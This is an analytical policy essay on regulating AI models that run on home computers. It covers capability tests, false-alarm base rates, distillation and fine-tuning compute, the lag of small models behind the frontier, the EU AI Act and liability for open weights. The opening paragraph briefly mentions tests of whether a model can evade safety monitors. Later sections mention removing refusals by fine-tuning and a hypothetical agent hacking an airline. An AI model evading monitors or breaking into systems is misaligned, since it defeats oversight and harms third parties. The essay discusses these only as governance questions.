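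Kaplan would replace a single cap with a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the laboratories. For a hobbyist's model, only the tests of the finished model make much sense, because there is no laboratory to audit.

### One model, two scores

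Even a good test of the finished model can give very different scores depending on the setup, meaning the software around the model. The setup can determine what information the model receives and keeps between steps, and which tools it has. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a reasoning test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in another post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If a law set the threshold at 80%, the model would fall below it with the first setup and above it with the second.

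Small choices in how a test is run can also affect a model's score. Epoch AI ran one model on a test 16 times and got an average score of 0.55, which differed from what others had reported. Epoch suspected the settings but couldn't find the exact cause, because testers often don't publish the prompt they used or how much randomness they allowed in the answers.

A legal test could specify a standard setup, which would be fair and repeatable. But users of a local model can write their own prompts, connect it to tools and retrain it, and they will share whatever works. A test in the standard setup would miss what the model can do after a year of these shared improvements. An exemption should depend on that later capability, as far as anyone can estimate it.

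Testers can approximate a model's full capability by removing its refusals, adding the best available tools, fine-tuning it on the dangerous task, and counting the highest score it gets. They would also need a safety margin for later improvements. A regulator could set that margin by retesting models from a year or two ago with current tools and seeing how far their scores have risen.

No plausible margin would cover every later improvement to a model. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 came mostly from reinforcement learning and equals about 19 months of progress at the frontier. A hobbyist couldn't afford that much extra training, but a well-funded company could apply it to someone else's open-weight model and publish the result. A 22-point margin would remove the exemption from most models worth running. It seems better to set the margin by what a skilled individual could do with a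 few thousand dollars, and to treat a company's heavily retrained version as a new model that needs its own test.

### False alarms and misses

Most small models are presumably harmless, which makes even an accurate test hard to use. In an invented example, volunteers publish 1,000 small models in a year, 10 of them dangerous. The test correctly classifies 95% of the dangerous models and 95% of the harmless ones.

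| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The test flags about 59 models, and only about 16% of those are dangerous. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so a test that wrongly flags a small percentage of them will flag more harmless models than there are dangerous ones. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the share of flagged models that are dangerous would fall to about 2%.

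Running a second test on the flagged models would help a lot if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. It would leave 11 or 12 models flagged, 78% of them dangerous, and the two tests together would miss about one dangerous model in ten. But two sets of written biology questions would probably misclassify many of the same models, so the second test should be of a different kind.

For these reasons, a flag should lead to closer examination, not straight to a ban. Since a false alarm is easier to undo than a miss, the first test should err toward flagging too many models, and the closer examination should be quick.

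The assumed 95% detection rate is also generous, because nobody could confirm it. Estimating how often a test catches dangerous models requires a set of models known to be dangerous, and few or none exist. Even if a regulator assembled ten and the test flagged them all, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### A fixed mark or a distance from the frontier

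A legislature could set a fixed threshold, such as 140 on the ECI, or cover any model within a certain distance of the frontier, as the EU and White House tests roughly do. The table compares that fixed threshold with a relative rule that covers models no more than 14 points, or about a year, behind Epoch's frontier trend on their release date. Both models in the table run on a gaming graphics card.

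| Model | Released | ECI | Frontier trend at release | Fixed mark of 140 | Within 14 points of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | 150.0 | Exempt | Covered |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | 159.8 | Covered | Exempt |

The relative rule covers the weaker model and exempts the stronger one. OpenAI could have made gpt-oss-20b exempt by releasing it unchanged about three weeks later. Epoch's error intervals are wide enough to reverse both results under the relative rule, but neither result under the fixed rule.

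A relative rule still has some merit in computer security, where the danger of a model depends partly on what defenders have. Last year's hacking ability is less useful to an attacker if defenders can use a better model to find and fix the same flaws first. That argument is much weaker for biology, because giving a laboratory a better chatbot doesn't make people immune to a pathogen. A relative rule also depends on knowing how capable the most advanced models are, and the leading companies have models they haven't released.

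A fixed mark stays tied to a level of ability, but more models that run at home cross it every year, as Vitalik Buterin feared. Whether this is a problem depends on why legislators chose the mark. If they chose a general-ability score of 140 because it was near the frontier at the time, it will soon cover models that have turned out to be harmless. If they chose a score on a hacking or biology test because experts had linked it to real harm, wider coverage is what they intended. They would still have to review the mark, since better defences could justify raising it. Fixed marks for specific dangers therefore make more sense than one for general ability, though a relative rule may suit hacking better.

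### Who would pay for the tests

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an automated test costs $100 per model and a specialist examination costs $50,000. Having specialists examine all 1,000 models in the earlier example would cost $50 million. Running the automated test on all of them and having specialists examine only the 59 flagged models would cost about $3 million.

If the developers of flagged models had to pay for their own examinations, harmless projects would pay 84% of the total. A student facing a $50,000 charge would delete the model or publish it anonymously. Developers who pay also tend to choose the tester, and a tester who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

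The government could pay instead, or charge the largest AI companies a fee. The companies would object to funding tests of other people's models, but $3 million is trivial to them. Alternatively, the hosting site could run the automated test when someone uploads a model, much as Hugging Face already scans files for malware. Models would then be checked cheaply where most people get them, although the private company running the site would have a say in what counts as dangerous.

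Testers wouldn't have to examine every upload from scratch, because many of the models that hobbyists share are quantised or lightly fine-tuned copies of a few popular originals. If a regulator tests the original thoroughly, including after fine-tuning, the result can reasonably apply to a copy unless someone has trained that copy on hazardous material. That is difficult to check, because the weights don't include a record of the training data.

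## How frontier abilities reach small models, and how quickly

In September 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2.5 32B, which correctly answered 47% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Seven months later it released Qwen3-32B, which is the same size, runs on the same gaming card and scored 67%. Random guessing gets 25%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 31% in June 2023. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and adds two models that developers built on Qwen2.5 32B between the two Alibaba releases.

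| Model | Released | How the developer made it | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | Ordinary training on 18 trillion tokens | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on a larger model's answers | 62% |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 32B | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | New training on 36 trillion tokens, then training in reasoning | 67% |

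### What a compute count registers

Better training data accounts for part of this kind of progress. Developers filter out repetitive or careless web pages and add worked problems, so the model learns more from each token. Better algorithms also get more out of each operation. Microsoft's phi-4, a 14B model released in December 2024, took about a quarter as much compute to train as Qwen2.5 32B but scored well above it on GPQA-Diamond, at 57.5%. Under a compute threshold, phi-4 would still count as the less worrying of the two.

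Longer training does raise a model's compute count, since training a model of a given size on twice as much data takes about twice the compute. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that, for a fixed amount of compute, developers get the best predictions by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. But a developer who wants a model to fit on a laptop does better to train a small one on far more data than that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of data to active parameters grew about threefold a year from 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models had around 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on more than 1,100 tokens per parameter.

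In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, using worked answers from its own R1 model. On the same assumptions as for DeepSeek's 70B model, the fine-tuning took roughly 10^21 operations, less than a three-thousandth of what Alibaba had already used to train Qwen2.5 32B. The score rose by 15 points.

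Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation and similar techniques can reach a given ability with up to about ten times less compute. Their examples range from 60% less to 50 times less, though they acknowledge that the experiments weren't designed to measure savings. They write that the EU AI Act doesn't address this reuse of models, and suggest either covering any distilled model whose teacher is above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first rule wouldn't cover DeepSeek's 32B model, because its teacher, R1, took only about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The second rule would cover it by lowering that threshold to 10^24.

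Reinforcement learning can add ability without a teacher. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers software can check, such as sums and programming tasks, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning and catch more of their own mistakes. The AI Act counts this computation along with other fine-tuning before release, but the addition may be too small to matter. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computation of the original training.

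Pistillo and Villalobos propose that American rules count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original compute. By a standard formula, 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest change distinguishable from noise. Their rule would spare hobbyists, but it would also leave out the fine-tuning of DeepSeek's distilled model, which brought a large improvement using about 0.03% of the original compute. The formula covers more of the same training, but the distilled model was trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, which is very different. They accept that there may be such exceptions.

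Quantisation lets a model run on cheaper machines without adding to its abilities, and it doesn't change a count of the compute used in training. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that storing weights at 4 bits lowers a model's score by 1 to 3 points on an index where the best laptop models scored in the 40s. The post also describes a volunteer's version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and would take 568 GB at 16 bits. The volunteer fitted it into 81 GB by storing most of the weights at about 2 bits and the most sensitive ones at 8.

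### Ability that users add after training

Users can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reports in *Qwen3.8 27B* that one model small enough to run at home scored 10 with reasoning switched off, 16 with a little reasoning and 20 with the most, using the same weights each time.

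Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can substitute for about 100 times more training computation. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^26, the American threshold. Beyond that, the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to add the computation used for heavy inference to the training total. That could work for a company that runs its own model, but a developer who publishes weights doesn't know how other people will run them.

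They also doubt that many developers will exploit this loophole, because it makes every request more expensive. That is a good point about a service with millions of users, but someone who runs a model on a computer that would otherwise sit idle overnight pays only for the electricity.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways governments could monitor, verify or control inference directly, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But the ratings are for large commercial providers, and he treats local models as a gap in their coverage. So regulating inference, the most developed alternative to counting training compute, doesn't solve the problem for home computers either.

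### How far behind the frontier a gaming card is

In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared frontier models with open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090. They used four measures:

- GPQA-Diamond
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam
- the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks
- LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers

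They concluded that the card could run models as good as the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a frontier model, in May 2024. The table lists the first card-size model in their data to equal or beat it on each measure.

| Measure | GPT-4o | First card-size model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 49% | QwQ-32B-Preview (56%), November 2024 | 6.5 months |
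| Intelligence Index | 30 | QwQ-32B-Preview (32), November 2024 | 6.5 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 74% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (74%), January 2025 | 8 months |
| LMArena | 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B (1,363), March 2025 | 10 months |

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, from August 2025, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, one point above the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released ten months earlier, but on MMLU-Pro it scored 52% to Claude's 77%. Someone who looked only at GPQA-Diamond would badly overestimate the model, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously. Tuning may not be the whole explanation, since a 4B model also has less room to store facts.

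### Newer measurements

General indexes showed a similar lag in early 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched it at medium. Gemma 4 came out eight months after GPT-5. The comparison slightly overstates how close the small models came, because GPT-5 also has a higher setting.

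Small models appear to lag the frontier by 10 to 12 months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI. The hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B scored 144.9 in February 2026. That was above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, but below OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier. The margins of error are wide enough that the lag could be a few months shorter or longer.

The two small models that matched GPT-5 did so with a different mix of abilities. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on agentic tasks, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. But on Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, which penalises made-up answers, the small models scored −42 and −45 while GPT-5 scored −10. Reasoning for longer doesn't recover a fact that the weights never stored, but a search engine can often supply it, so this weakness matters less when the user connects the model to the internet.

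The lag is longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models of any size on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. If small models also fall about four months further behind on private tests, their lag of 6 to 12 months becomes roughly 10 to 16.

Evidence on agentic work is thinner and more mixed. Simon Couch, a programmer, tests models by having an AI agent find some lines of code, move them into a new function and replace the originals. He repeats the task ten times. In December 2025, frontier models succeeded in 80 to 100% of runs, while every model he could comfortably run on his laptop failed every time. Four months later, *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (Couch, 2026) reported that this had changed. *8B LLMs can almost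 do basic agentic coding* (Couch, 2026) reports that by September an 8B model was completing a simpler version of the task 8 times out of 10. This is only one easy task, but it shows how abruptly a small model can go from useless to useful at something.

The gap between small and large models may reappear on harder tasks. In August 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis then moved to a harder index, which includes a private test of long office tasks (Artificial Analysis, *AI Model Evaluations*). Qwen 3.8 27B scores 20 on the new index. The drop from 52 doesn't by itself show that the gap widened, because the scale changed. But several larger models score 36 to 55 on Artificial Analysis' subject indexes, which are built from many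 of the same tests. The indexes aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the near-tie in August was partly due to easier tests.

The near-tie also complicates the forecast in Osman's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that one RTX 5090 would run a model in the class of GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. On the old index, Alibaba had practically achieved this by August.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has directly measured performance on longer tasks, but for bigger models. It found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work autonomously about as well as frontier models from late 2024. That is a lag of six to nine months for models that need a server. A model small enough to run on a gaming card would presumably be further behind.

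### Falling prices and the dispute over the rate

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by archived prices per token, then fitted a trend that controlled for the model's score. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it generates many tokens. For the cheapest models at each level of performance, the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year between 2024 and 2025.

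Some of that came from competition and cheaper chips. To account for this, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left about a threefold improvement a year from better algorithms. The figure behind MIRI's treaty is also threefold, but it is for training models rather than running them.

How fast prices fall varies a lot with the level of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Earlier work on price per token found falls of up to 1,000-fold. The fast end of this range matters more for an exemption, because the abilities that worry regulators are usually recent.

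Estimates vary even more for how fast the training compute needed for a given ability falls. Direct estimates in the paper behind the ECI range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10. Epoch AI's table shows why. It lists Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10^26 operations and Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24, and Kimi scores slightly higher. These figures imply that the compute needed for that ability fell 86-fold in under seven months, but much of that fall comes from xAI using an unusually large amount of compute for Grok 4. Epoch also calls the Grok 4 compute figure speculative.

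People in this dispute are often measuring two different rates of progress. Threefold a year is a reasonable estimate of how fast training methods improve when developers start from scratch. Developers who follow the leaders can improve faster, because they can train on the leaders' outputs and already know which ideas work. These followers make most local models, so the faster rate is probably more relevant here, although it also includes any gains from tuning to benchmarks.

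If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in about two years and five months an ability that now takes 10^26 operations, the American threshold, would need only as much compute as Qwen3-32B's training used. If it falls tenfold a year, that would happen in 14 months. The ability still might not fit into 32 billion parameters, particularly if it depends on storing many facts.

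### What the lag would mean for long tasks

A lag in months can be converted into task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If local models follow the same path some months later,

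ratio of frontier to local task length = 2^(lag in months / 3.6)

| Lag | Local tasks are shorter by a factor of | Local horizon when the frontier is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 16 months | 22 | 1.2 hours |

This assumes that the lag on ordinary benchmarks carries over to long tasks, but it may not, because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake, while one at 98% has an even chance of finishing only 34. A difference of one percentage point on a short test can therefore halve the length of task a model can manage. Home computers also have less memory for the record of a long task. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that output slows by 30 to 50% once that record passes about 10,000 tokens.

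Even the bottom row would have been close to the frontier in early 2025, when the best models managed tasks of about an hour. METR's tasks are mostly software, so the table is a poor guide to how well models can do laboratory work or commit fraud.

### Why any fixed line is overtaken

Models that run on home computers will eventually cross any fixed line on ability, and their lag of about a year behind the frontier suggests roughly when. If the frontier keeps gaining 14 ECI points a year, home models would reach a line drawn at today's best score in about one year, and a line 14 points higher in about two. Each further 14 points would delay the crossing by about another year, but would also exempt more capable models from oversight.

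A fixed limit on memory or training compute exempts more capable models over time, because small models keep improving. Apple's best laptop had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the best model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on one version of the Intelligence Index. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* calls this a doubling every 10.7 months, though a model scoring 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one scoring 20. A law exempting any model that needed less than 128 GB would have applied to the same machines throughout, but the models it exempted would have become much more capable.

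If the exemption line moved with the frontier, most home models would stay exempt, but the level of ability it allowed would rise by about 14 points a year without anyone deciding that the new level was safe.

### Do defenders keep their lead?

Some people think this drift is tolerable because large models improve too, and defenders can rent better models than criminals can run at home. There is good technical reason to expect large models to stay ahead, since better data and algorithms help them as well as small models, and distillation needs a stronger model to copy. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose even as the price of reaching a given score fell, because developers kept building larger models that reasoned for longer.

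The measured gaps mostly support this view. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, and that model is almost certainly too large to run on a gaming card. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found in 2025 that open models hadn't caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months. The gap may even be growing. The best models scored about 159 on the ECI in spring 2026, and Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* page now lists a best score of 173.

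But a lead in ability protects people only if defenders use it in time. Epoch's researchers gave an open-weight model the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and the model turned them into working attacks. The developers had already repaired those flaws, so a better model on their side wouldn't have helped anyone still waiting for the update. The lead matters even less against a new pathogen.

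The lag also helps regulators by giving them notice. If a test finds that this month's best closed model can help a novice do something catastrophic, home models will probably be able to do the same within a year or so, which leaves about that long to strengthen defences or change an exemption. Under the July FRONTIER Act, one review cycle and the wait before an increase takes effect could together take two and a half years. At the current pace, home models would gain about 35 ECI points in that time, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5.

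## Who carries duties for open, fine-tuned and distilled models

Alibaba trained the original weights for DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, DeepSeek fine-tuned them, Hugging Face hosted the files, and volunteers published quantised copies. Someone who ran one of those copies at home might never have dealt with any of these parties, and could have retrained the model again.

Most AI laws are written for cases where one company builds a model, runs it on its own servers and can test, monitor, repair or withdraw it. The table shows who can do each of these once the weights are public.

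| Duty | Original developer | Someone who fine-tunes and republishes | Hosting site | Home user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Yes | Yes, for the new version | Simple automated tests | Rarely |
| Watch for misuse | No | No | No | Only their own use |
| Repair a fault | Can publish a new version | Can publish a new version | No | Can install the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Can stop distributing it | Can stop distributing their version | Can delete its copy | Can delete their copy |

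None of the parties in the table can monitor or recall every copy of an open-weight model. A law that requires the developer to do either therefore bans publication in practice, even if lawmakers didn't intend that. They can avoid this by exempting open-weight developers from the whole law, or only from the duties they can't perform.

### What the EU asks of an open-source developer

The EU AI Act chose a third approach, which is to lift some paperwork. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a free and open-source general-purpose model doesn't have to:

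- keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities
- prepare documentation for companies that build the model into their products
- appoint a representative in the EU if the provider is based elsewhere

The provider must still have a copyright policy and supply a training summary. These requirements make sense for open models too, because the weights don't show what the developer trained the model on.

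To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. A model whose licence forbids modification therefore doesn't qualify, even if many people have modified it anyway. The Commission adds a condition against monetising the model.

The EU AI Act's relief for open models ends if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Open weights can make up for some missing paperwork, since a company can download the model and test how it behaves, but they don't make a dangerous model safer. The provider of an open model above that threshold therefore has the same duties as OpenAI or Google.

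Some of those duties suit open-weight models poorly. The Commission says providers must continuously assess and reduce systemic risks. An open-weight developer can keep assessing its model after publication, but can do very little to reduce the risks. Protecting the weights from theft is also pointless once anyone can download them. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk category, which is sensible for open-weight models because users can remove most safeguards.

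When a developer uploads its model to someone else's repository, the guidelines treat the developer, not the repository, as the provider. If volunteers build a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them. Under the Act's definition, a model is supplied only "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A hobbyist who publishes a model purely for fun may therefore fall outside the rules, although the Commission would decide that case by case.

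A developer can also keep its model off the EU market by clearly excluding distribution and use there. If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. The guidelines describe no similar transfer to a person who ignores the exclusion and downloads the weights for private use, so that copy would apparently have no provider.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

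The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model takes over responsibility for it. The Commission considers a modifier to be the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

For Qwen3-32B, which took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the line is

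6.9 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A modifier would need to train on about 12 trillion tokens to reach that level. A thousand H100s could do that much training in about 67 days. Eight RTX 5090 gaming cards would need more than 40 years, even at peak speed.

If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the line much lower, at a third of the general threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a model without systemic risk. The table compares both lines with some common kinds of fine-tuning, assuming $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed.

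| Modification of a 32B model | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist's fine-tuning | 10 million | 2 × 10^18 | $3 |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuning on R1's answers | about 5 billion | 10^21 | $1,300 |
| EU line, original compute unknown | 174 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | $47,000 |
| EU line for Qwen3-32B | 12 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | $3.2 million |

Hobbyists fall far below both lines. DeepSeek's fine-tuning would have too, though it raised the model's score on graduate-level science questions by 15 points, so DeepSeek would not have become the model's provider under this test. Only companies that continue the original training on a very large scale, perhaps to add a language or a whole scientific field, could cross the higher line. The Commission concedes that few modifications meet the test today and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

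The lower line could catch a well-funded start-up or a university laboratory, and whether it applies depends on what the original developer discloses. Alibaba said how many tokens it used to train Qwen3, so anyone can work out the higher line. If Alibaba had published the weights without that number, a modifier who couldn't estimate it would have become a provider after about one-seventieth as much training as the higher line allows. The open-source exemption makes missing figures more likely because it removes the duty to write the documents in which a developer would naturally record them.

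A modifier who crosses the line with a model that poses no systemic risk becomes a provider, but only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. It can also claim the open-source relief if its version qualifies. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

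The one-third test has the same weakness as SB 1047's fine-tuning line, because a person can train away a model's refusals with far less than a millionth of the original compute. The Commission's underlying test includes changes in systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only indicative, so an official could argue that such a person had become the provider. But a modifier who relied on the figure would have good reason to complain. Taken literally, the figure also ignores cumulative changes. Four companies could each add 30% to the same model's training compute in turn, more than doubling it, without any of them crossing the line.

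Ball's draft statute has the opposite problem, because under it any fine-tuning makes a person the developer of the result. A rule could combine a high compute threshold with a second test based on what the modifier did. Anyone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards or trained it on hazardous material, and then published the result, would be responsible for that version however little compute they used. Someone who fine-tuned a model to write better Portuguese would not take on that responsibility. Intent is harder to prove than compute is to measure, but people who publish uncensored models usually advertise them as uncensored.

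Ball's draft also separates four ways of distributing a model: publishing the weights, publishing the weights with the code and training data, running the model as a service, and installing it on a device. These categories would let a legislature give each kind of developer only the duties it can perform. For example, someone who fine-tunes a model can monitor its use if they run it as a service, but not if they only publish the weights.

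### Distilled models and their teachers

Distillation adds another party, the developer of the stronger model whose answers are used to train the new one. That developer may not have known about this use, and its terms of service may have forbidden it.

New York's legislature dropped the RAISE Act's clause on distilled models. The clause had a $5 million cost test and put the duties on the developer of the distilled model, not the developer of the teacher model it learned from. Under the final law, the teacher model's size doesn't affect the duties of the distilled model's developer.

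The clause would have missed the distilled models that people run at home. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, far too few for it to count as a frontier model under the bill, so none of the models DeepSeek distilled from it would have been covered, whatever they cost. The 32B model would also have fallen just below the $5 million cost test, even if DeepSeek's and Alibaba's spending were combined. DeepSeek's fine-tuning cost about $1,300, and Alibaba's original training would have cost about $4.9 million at the same rental price.

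California's SB 53 has no distillation clause, and its threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute makes one hard to infer. A company uses far less compute than that when it distils a frontier model into a small one or lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model.

The EU has no clause for teachers either, but it does count the computation used to generate artificial training data when it compares a model with the 10^25 line. The addition is tiny. R1 activates 37 billion parameters per token, so generating 5 billion tokens of answers takes

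2 × (37 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) = 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about a ten-thousandth of what Alibaba used to train the 32B model.

Any distillation clause would be hard to enforce because a model's weights don't record which model was its teacher. If the teacher is a closed model, its developer may have evidence in its logs, such as a group of accounts that sent millions of similar questions. If the teacher is an open-weight model running on the distiller's own computers, nobody else has any record. The clause would therefore work best against people who copy closed models, and enforcing it would mostly depend on help from the companies they copy. Testing the finished model avoids this problem, since the danger depends on what the model can do, regardless of how it learned to do it.

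### The SAFE AI Act and liability for other people's versions

The dispute over the SAFE AI Act is about how far a developer's responsibility should extend along this chain. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to 2 December. Critics say the bill would end the release of open-weight models by requiring a licence to publish them and making developers liable for versions that others fine-tune later.

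*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill about the most advanced models. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reporting, with civil penalties for violations, and provide emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy, one of the sponsors, says companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before systems go into wide use. The announcement doesn't mention open weights or fine-tuning.

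The complaint about licensing fits Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act better. Under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it, the model would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it. This differs legally from licensing because a developer would not need a permit if nobody objected. In practice, a developer waiting for test results could find the two much alike.

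Nobody can recall published weights, so a cautious official would probably block some open-weight models while allowing equally capable cloud services. That would make publishing weights harder, but would end the practice only if officials refused nearly every frontier model or took so long before approving them that each one was out of date.

The liability rule is the more serious threat. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a person asks an agent to find a cheap flight and it breaks into an airline's computers. The user didn't ask for the break-in, so it was presumably unintended, and the developer would have to pay. The case would be different if the user had ordered the break-in, because the model would have done what the user intended.

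Now suppose that a stranger had fine-tuned the agent first. The outcome depends on whose model it is, and a statute could answer in several ways:

| Who is liable for a fine-tuned version | Effect on publication | Effect on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer, always | A company with assets would probably stop publishing weights | Can sue someone able to pay |
| Whoever fine-tuned it, always | Little effect on large developers, but volunteers could face ruin | Often can't recover anything |
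| The original developer, unless the change caused the harm | Moderate, depending on who has to prove the cause | Depends on difficult technical evidence |

Neither Hashim and colleagues' summary nor the sponsors' announcement specifies which of these the bill would adopt. The critics are probably right about the first. Suppose a hypothetical model had a million copies in use, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing $10 million of damage by itself. The expected damage would be $10 million a year. A company that charged a million users $20 a month would have $240 million in annual revenue and could insure against the loss. A company that gave the weights away would have no income from those users, no way to repair their copies, and no knowledge of what other people had trained into them.

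But the objection is to one possible definition, which a few lines of text could change. The original developer could stay liable for faults already in the weights it published, while anyone who republished a substantially altered version became liable for faults the alteration introduced. The developer would still have a strong reason to test its model, including after common kinds of fine-tuning. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, and most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

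The direct effect on home users also depends on which models the bill counts as frontier. If it used a threshold close to the state laws' 10^26, almost no model that runs on a gaming card would count. The indirect effect could still be large, because developers make many small models from big open-weight ones.

### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Slater argues that open developers need suitable obligations, not a general exemption. His main example of a duty that ignored what developers know and control is California's 2025 age-range law, which required operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup. Apple and Microsoft have accounts and the staff to build such a system, but many versions of Linux come from volunteers and have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make programmers responsible for merely contributing code that somebody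 else put into an operating system.

In response, legislators narrowed the bill to complete consumer operating systems and applications, leaving out their components. They also exempted anyone who distributes the software under an open licence. Colorado took a similar approach. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, largely exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity and has lighter rules for some organisations that maintain it.

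The age law is a favourable example for Slater. Most children use devices from a few large companies, so the law still reaches most of them without covering Linux, and a missing age signal does little harm. But if a dangerous model's developer is exempt, there may be no company further down the supply chain to take on its duties, and a single copy could cause the damage.

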